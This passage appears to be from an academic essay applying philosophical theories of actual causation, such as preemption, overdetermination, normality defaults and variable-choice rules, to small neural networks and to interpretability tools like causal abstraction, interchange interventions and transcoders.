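Many components fall between S and P. Suppose a main head adds 1 to the right token's logit, and a second head adds 0.3 while the main head is working and 0.7 after the main head is removed. The second head's standing contribution is 0.3 and its response is 0.4, so it is already partly active before the removal.

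The model's top choice also depends on the other tokens. Suppose these two heads are the only contributors to the right token's logit, and the model chooses whichever token has the highest logit. With the main head removed, the right token has a logit of 0.7, or 0.3 if we also hold the second head at its original value. The result depends on the logit of the runner-up:

| Runner-up's logit | Main head removed | Main head removed, second head held | Resembles |
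|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | same choice | same choice | symmetric overdetermination |
| 0.5 | same choice | choice changes | preemption |
| 0.8 | choice changes | choice changes | a but-for cause |

The two heads behave identically in all three rows. An average over many prompts can therefore combine decisions that resemble overdetermination, preemption and simple dependence, even if the heads' contributions never vary. To classify a single decision, a researcher needs the second head's standing contribution, its response and the runner-up's logit for that prompt.

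## How much internal detail settles the question

The experiments on language models treat a whole head or layer as one component, so they can't detect what happens inside it. Two routes that reach the same component may look symmetric even though one blocks the other inside it. A fourth small network, R, has this arrangement.

### Network R

R has the same first and second layers as S, so b1 copies a1 and b2 copies a2. Its output stage contains one extra unit, g:

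g = b2 AND NOT b1, and y = b1 OR g.

In S, the output is y = b1 OR b2. If b1 is on, y is 1 in both R and S. If b1 is off, g equals b2, so y equals b2 in both. The outputs therefore match for any values of b1 and b2. No intervention on the a and b units can distinguish R from S, just as none on the shared first layer can distinguish S from P. Observing the a and b units doesn't help either, because the first two layers of R and S are identical.

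At (1, 1), g is 0 because b1 is 1. If x1 had been 0, g would have been 1 and kept the output at 1. This is the same preemption as in P, one layer later. For a fair comparison, we can also give S an extra unit that copies b2, so that g = b2 and y = b1 OR g. The contrasting run is again (0, 0).

| At (1, 1) | S with a copying unit | R |
|---|---|---|
| Value of g | 1 | **0** |
| Output after noising b1 | 1 | 1 |
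| Output after denoising g | 1 | **0** |
| Output after noising b1, holding g at its recorded value | 1 | **0** |

Someone who measures only the a and b units will classify R as symmetric, while someone who also measures g will conclude that x1 preempts x2. Halpern and Hitchcock accept this kind of dependence on the model. In their view, the choice of variables is partly subjective, but once a modeler has chosen them, the world determines which equations are correct. The value of g in R is therefore a matter of fact, but a claim that a network is preemptive is incomplete until it specifies the variables.

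### More detail can reverse the verdict again

Adding detail to a model can remove preemption as well as reveal it. Halpern and Hitchcock consider a sequence of increasingly detailed models in which the verdict keeps changing. They write that a lawyer could fairly object if an opponent picked one model from the middle of such a sequence. If the verdict stops changing after some point, that is a strong reason to accept the model at that point.

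The verdict can change repeatedly in a small network. Suppose the first two layers are as in S and the output stage has three units:

- g = b2 AND NOT b1
- d = b1 AND NOT b2
- k = b1 AND b2

The output is y = g OR d OR k, which is again the same function. At (1, 1), only k is on. We can leave out some of these units by substituting their equations into the equation for y, as we did earlier with hidden units.

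| Output-stage units in the model | Equation for y | Verdict at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| none | b1 OR b2 | symmetric overdetermination |
| g | b1 OR g | x1 preempts x2 |
| d | b2 OR d | x2 preempts x1 |
| g, d and k | g OR d OR k | x1 and x2 produce the output together |

Each model correctly predicts the result of every intervention on the variables it contains. In the full model, each input is a cause under Halpern's 2015 definition. Lowering x1 while holding g at 0 turns off k and the output, and so does lowering x2 while holding d at 0. Because k needs both inputs, this is neither preemption nor symmetric overdetermination.

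In a network, such a sequence ends because there are finitely many units to add. But the units run on a computer, which has its own operations. Many programming languages evaluate "b1 or b2" by checking b1 first and skipping b2 if b1 is true. If someone wrote the output of S this way, one route would cut off the other in the program but not among the units. S would still be symmetric, because that claim is about its units.

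### Matching equations, different judgments

The problem with R is a missing variable. Philosophers have also found pairs of stories, called structural isomorphs, that have the same equations and values but in which people judge the causes differently. McDonald's *Essential Structure for Causal Models* works through a pair that goes back to Eric Hiddleston. In the first story, Suzy's and Billy's rocks reach a window together and shatter it. In the second, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison the king's coffee. The king's bodyguard has already put an antidote in it, as he compulsively does every morning, and the king survives.

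| Variable | Overdetermination | Bogus prevention |
|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | Suzy throws | the assassin does not add poison |
| Y = 1 | Billy throws | the bodyguard adds the antidote |
| Z = 1 | the window shatters | the king survives |

Both stories have the equation Z = max(X, Y), since the window stays intact only if nobody throws, and the king dies only if there is poison and no antidote. All three variables equal 1 in both stories. It is natural to call Billy's throw a cause of the shattering, but the antidote did not save the king, because there was no poison. A rule that uses only the equations and values must treat Billy's throw and the antidote alike, so it gets one of them wrong.

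This resembles the argument about function-level explanations, but the equations contain much more information than the function. They specify the result of every intervention on the variables, not just the output for each input.

The same thing can happen with a single network. Suppose an insurer uses S to decide whether to pay a claim. Let x1 be high if there is no fraud alert, and x2 be high if a reviewer has cleared the customer, which would override an alert. For a cleared customer with no alert, the input is (1, 1) and the insurer pays. Few people would say that the clearance caused the payment. But when the bank uses S to refuse a loan because of missed payments and debt, most people would say that both caused the refusal. The weights and activations are the same in the two cases, so the difference must come from what the inputs represent.

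Preemption also has an isomorph, a different story with the same equations and values. In the first story, Suzy throws a rock and breaks a window, and Billy would have thrown if she had not. With X for Suzy's throw, Y for Billy's and Z for the window breaking, the equations are Y = 1 − X and Z = max(X, Y). In the second story, the bodyguard accidentally spills antidote into the king's coffee. The assassin has to poison the king but doesn't want to kill him, so she adds the poison only because she sees that the antidote is there. If X = 1 means that there is antidote, Y = 1 that there is no poison and Z = 1 that the king survives, the equations and values are the same as in the first story. A rule that uses only these and counts Suzy's throw as a cause must also count the antidote as a cause of the king's survival, although the antidote removed only a danger it had created.

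When x2 is high, P also has these equations, because b2 is then on exactly when a1 is off. Finding P's equations and values in a network therefore does not guarantee that people will call the first input the cause.

### The answer from defaults

The most common response is to add information about what is normal. Hall argues in *Structural Equations and Causation* (2007) that the standard approaches fail because they don't distinguish a system's default states from deviations. Hitchcock also distinguishes default from deviant outcomes in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason* (2007). He suspects that no single coherent concept underlies our causal judgments, and that various factors influence those judgments in conflicting ways.

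Halpern and Hitchcock formalize the idea by ranking possible worlds, with higher numbers for less normal ones. As in the 2005 definition, to show that something is a cause, we must find an alternative world in which the candidate is different and the outcome does not occur. They add the requirement that this world be at least as normal as the actual one. To show that the antidote saved the king, we need a world with poison and no antidote. They reject that world because it is less normal than the actual one, in which nobody added poison. To show that Billy's throw was a cause, we need a world in which neither child throws, which is perfectly normal.

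However, the ranks they give don't produce this result. They assign rank 0 to worlds with neither poison nor antidote, rank 1 to worlds with either one, and rank 2 to worlds with both. The actual world contains only the antidote, so it has rank 1. But the world with only poison also has rank 1, so it is normal enough, and the antidote counts as a cause. We can easily fix this by giving poisoning a higher rank than adding an antidote, since poisoning is surely rarer and breaks a moral norm. But then we have adjusted the ranking to get the result we wanted.

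Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledge that a modeler could block any causal claim by ranking the actual world as more normal than every alternative that would support the claim. They reply that research on human judgment limits the choice of ranking, because it identifies the kinds of norms people actually use.

McDonald objects that these norms can conflict, and that a full theory would have to settle which one prevails. If causes depend on social conventions, such as who may take pens from a department's office, they also depend on what people think. Nappo (2016), in *Causal Models and Default*, argues that the ranking predicts conflicting intuitions in cases where our judgments are firm. He concludes that structural equations are useful for representing causal structure but can't give a complete theory of causes, with or without defaults.

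### Whether a network's units have defaults

Two of the norms that Halpern and Hitchcock list might apply to a network's units. One is what happens most often, and the other is how a part is supposed to function, which they illustrate with hearts and spark plugs.

For a diagram of neurons that has exactly P's equations, *Causation, Production, and Dependence* stipulates that 0 ("off") is the default for every variable and 1 is a deviation. This convention is reasonable in a philosopher's diagram. It is harder to justify in a trained network, because which state counts as "off" can be an accident of how the network encodes information.

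We can replace b2 in P with a unit c that fires exactly when b2 would not:

c = [a1 − a2 ≥ −½], and y = [b1 − c ≥ −½].

The network computes the same function, and a1 still blocks the second route. But at (1, 1) the blocked state is now coded as 1, and 0 means that the second route is active. If 0 is always the default, the blocked state is a default in one version and a deviation in the other, although only the encoding has changed.

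A default based on frequency depends on the data. If nine in ten loan applicants have high debt and no missed payments, b2 is usually on in P, and its being off at (1, 1) is unusual. If the bank starts to attract other customers, the default changes while the weights stay the same.

Proper functioning is no easier to apply. A spark plug has a job because someone designed it to ignite fuel. Training, however, adjusts the weights to improve the output, and in P the inhibitory weight never affects the output. Training on the output therefore gives no reason to say that b2 should fire or stay silent when both inputs are high.

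Researchers already use something like a default when they noise a unit, because they have to choose a replacement value. But they choose that value to suit the question, and different values can be right for different experiments.

We don't need defaults to tell S from P, or R from S once we have included g, because those networks differ in their equations and in the value of a unit. Defaults matter for cases like the insurer's, where the relevant norms concern fraud alerts and reviewers, not units.

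### Rules for choosing variables

McDonald wants to explain the isomorphs without norms, by restricting which models we may use. Her rule, Evident Mediation, concerns any variable W that depends on X and affects Z. If Z no longer depends on X once we know W, then W fully mediates between them, and we can leave it out. For example, if only Suzy throws, her rock hitting the window fully mediates between her throw and the window breaking. If the equation for Z still needs both X and W, then W only partially mediates, and leaving it out makes the model unsuitable.

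In the story of the assassin and the compulsive bodyguard, the missing variable is whether any antidote neutralizes any poison. Call it N:

N = min(1 − X, Y), and Z = max(X, N).

X appears in both equations, so N partially mediates, and the rule requires us to include it. To test the antidote, we follow the route from the antidote (Y) through neutralization (N) to the king's survival (Z). There is actually no poison, so the king survives with or without the antidote. If there were poison, the antidote would neutralize it and N would become 1. But the test for causes requires the variables on the route to keep their actual values, and N is actually 0, so the antidote is not a cause. When two rocks arrive together, there is no neutralization to add, and both throws remain causes.

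R's output stage has these same equations, with b1 for X, b2 for Y and g for N. McDonald also uses them for late preemption, where N is whether Billy's rock hits the window. The rule therefore requires us to include g in a model of R, whereas the copying unit added to S is optional because it fully mediates. The rule also requires b2 in a model of P, which explains why the earlier table of theories treated P like S when we removed the internal units. In the network with g, d and k, each of the three partially mediates when we add it alone, so the rule rejects all the partial models in favor of the complete one.

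This rule is easier to apply to networks than to most situations. McDonald admits that it may be hard to know whether a model omits a partial mediator, and suggests relying partly on whether the model's verdicts match our intuitions. In a small network, we can check every unit instead.

The insurer's case is more awkward. McDonald claims that if a safeguard has nothing to guard against, we can always add a variable for whether it prevented anything, but no unit in S represents this. We could define such a variable on paper, "the clearance overrode an alert", but its value would follow logically from x1 and x2. McDonald, like Halpern and Hitchcock, requires different variables to stand for logically independent events, since it makes no sense to intervene on a variable while holding fixed the others that define it. So by her rule the clearance is a cause of the payment if the insurer uses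 S, but not if the insurer uses R, where g is a real unit that does the overriding. If that seems wrong, it is probably because we are judging the insurer's procedure and not the network.

The spilled antidote remains a problem too. The rule requires a variable for neutralization there as well, but adding the variable doesn't stop the antidote from counting as a cause. McDonald suggests that this may be acceptable, but concedes that theories with norms have an advantage for anyone who finds it unacceptable.

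### Fitting an algorithm to a network

Researchers studying a large model must choose which variables to use. One approach is to propose a simple algorithm and test whether the network implements it. In Geiger and colleagues' causal abstraction framework, an alignment map translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. The usual test, an interchange intervention, patches a variable's value from one run into another and checks whether the network's output matches what the algorithm would return after the same swap.

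Suppose we test whether S implements P's algorithm, whose two intermediate variables are B1 and B2. The obvious map matches B1 to b1 and B2 to b2. If we take B2's value from the (1, 1) run and insert it into the (0, 0) run, the algorithm returns 0, because B2 was blocked in the (1, 1) run. S returns 1 when we do the same with b2, so it correctly fails the test. This is the earlier test of denoising b2.

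But suppose the map can be any function of the whole layer. Then we can read S's second layer like this:

| (b1, b2) in S | Read as (B1, B2) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (2, 2) | (1, 1) | 1 |

No input produces the last row, but we need it for swaps that set both variables to 1. The output unit adds b1 and b2, so it still returns 1. To carry out a swap, we compute the new values of B1 and B2 and set the layer to a state that maps to them. The output now always equals B1 OR B2, and S passes every interchange test as an implementation of P. With the mirror-image map, it passes as an implementation of Q. The blocking occurs in the map, which takes (1, 1) to (1, 0), and not in S.

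Sutter and colleagues proved a much more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025). Under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted map can align any network with any algorithm, so a perfect score with such a map is no evidence of preemption.

The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps, and this works here. B2 has to be 0 at (0, 0) and (1, 0), and 1 at (0, 1). A linear function with those values must be 1 at (1, 1), where P's algorithm needs 0. But the remedy fails if we allow even a single threshold after the linear step, because [b2 − b1 ≥ ½] gives the required value for every input, and S again appears to contain a blocked backup.

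A strict restriction can also be wrong, since a network may encode something that no linear map can recover. R and S have the same second layer, but only R goes on to compute "b2 and not b1", so we can't identify the network from that layer, whatever map we use. To support a claim of preemption, a researcher should therefore find the later unit that uses the blocked value and change it.

### When two models share an interpretation

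Even without elaborate maps, one behavior can have several explanations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits. This holds whether researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the network, or start with a circuit and then interpret it. A circuit that fits a preemptive algorithm may therefore fit a symmetric one equally well, and a researcher would have to rule that out separately.

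Sun and Toneva try to avoid the problem by asking only whether two models share an interpretation, without specifying what it is. Their method makes variants of each model by changing components that don't affect its behavior on the task. It then checks whether a model's hidden activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other model. Two sets of activations are closer if a linear transformation can convert one into the other more accurately. The score is 1 if the comparison can't distinguish the models and 0 if it always can.

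They tested this on models that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They devised six algorithms by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and generated 100 transformers for each. All 600 were at least 96% accurate, so their outputs were nearly the same. The score averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting. Hidden activations can thus reveal differences that don't show up in the outputs.

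On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies, which found different circuits in the two families.

The method may still ignore the difference between S and P. It assumes that a model keeps its interpretation when a component that doesn't affect its behavior is changed. In P, the connection from a1 to b2 never affects the output. If connections count as components, the method permits removing that connection, which turns P into S, so the two share an interpretation by definition. If only whole units count, this can't happen, because every unit in P is necessary for some input. Under the same assumption, the method would also permit changes to a dormant backup head that researchers had left out of a circuit, and models with and without that head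 would count as equivalent.

Sun and Toneva argue that we can't sensibly say when two interpretations are equivalent without fixing a level of abstraction, and they define an interpretation relative to one. For claims about preemption, that level must include the blocking connection.

This also limits one of the uses they propose, which is to study a small model in place of a large one when the two share an interpretation, such as Pythia-160M in place of Pythia-2.8B in their experiment. They also mention a finding that larger models need more components for the same interpretation. Some of the extra components could be backups, and a study of the small model wouldn't find them.

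### Replacement networks

Many studies of large models examine a second network, trained to be easier to interpret, instead of the model's own units, because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. One type, the transcoder, takes the same input as one of the model's MLPs and learns to reproduce that MLP's output. It has many more hidden units than the MLP, but only a few are active at a time. These units are called features, and researchers label each one according to the text that activates it. A sparse autoencoder is similar, but reproduces its own input. If one feature suppresses another in such a network, the model itself may not contain that preemption.

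In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) developed what they believe are the first formal guarantees for replacing an MLP in a language model with a transcoder. They start with a sentence and variants of it that use synonyms, and construct a region of activations around them. A verifier then proves that, everywhere in that region, each coordinate of the transcoder's output is within δ of the MLP's. They call the replacement faithful if δ is small enough.

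The bounds for GPT-2 were large, especially in later layers, and generally larger for transcoders than for sparse autoencoders. A transcoder could entirely omit a contribution to the layer's output smaller than δ, so it might not include a weak but active second route. Retraining one sparse autoencoder with the verifier's bound as part of the training objective reduced the bound by about 90%.

But even a bound of zero wouldn't show that the two networks work in the same way. Suppose an MLP receives two numbers u1 and u2, neither of them negative, and outputs the larger. Write r(z) for the output of a rectified linear unit, max(z, 0). The MLP could compute

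½ · [r(u1 + u2) + r(u1 − u2) + r(u2 − u1)],

and the transcoder could compute

r(u1) + r(u2 − u1).

Both formulas always give the larger number, so δ is exactly 0. When u1 and u2 are both 1, the only active unit in the MLP is the first, which receives equal input from both numbers. In the transcoder, the first feature is active and the second is inactive because u1 cancels u2. Someone who read the features would conclude that the first input had preempted the second. If they read another transcoder that is just as accurate, r(u2) + r(u1 − u2), they would conclude that the second had preempted the first.

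Training may even favor the misleading transcoder, because transcoders are supposed to have few active features. The transcoder above has one active feature at each of (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), whereas one that copied the MLP would have one, two and two, respectively. A penalty on the number of active features would therefore favor the transcoder above, which shows preemption where the MLP has none.

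The problem is the same as for explanations of a whole classifier, because δ compares two functions. Ladner and Althoff's check verifies only that the outputs are close, although they describe it as verifying "mechanism equivalence". To establish that the transcoder and the MLP share a case of preemption, one would have to intervene on matching units in both and compare the results. That requires a map from the transcoder's features to the MLP's units, which is difficult to choose.

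The features also change easily. Ladner and Althoff compared the 20 most active features before and after paraphrasing a sentence, and divided the number of features in both lists by the number in either. For GPT-2's transcoders, this overlap was 0.70 in the worst layer after they replaced one word with a synonym, and 0.38 after a language model rephrased the whole sentence. For its sparse autoencoders, the figures were 0.27 and 0.05. Even after the retraining, they could prove that only two or three of the top 20 would survive every change in the region. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, whose next-token prediction changed for 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases.

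Backups are also difficult to study because the guarantee applies only inside the region around the original sentence. To find a backup, researchers remove an earlier component, which can push the activations outside that region. The transcoder may then respond quite differently from the MLP, just when the backup is supposed to take over.
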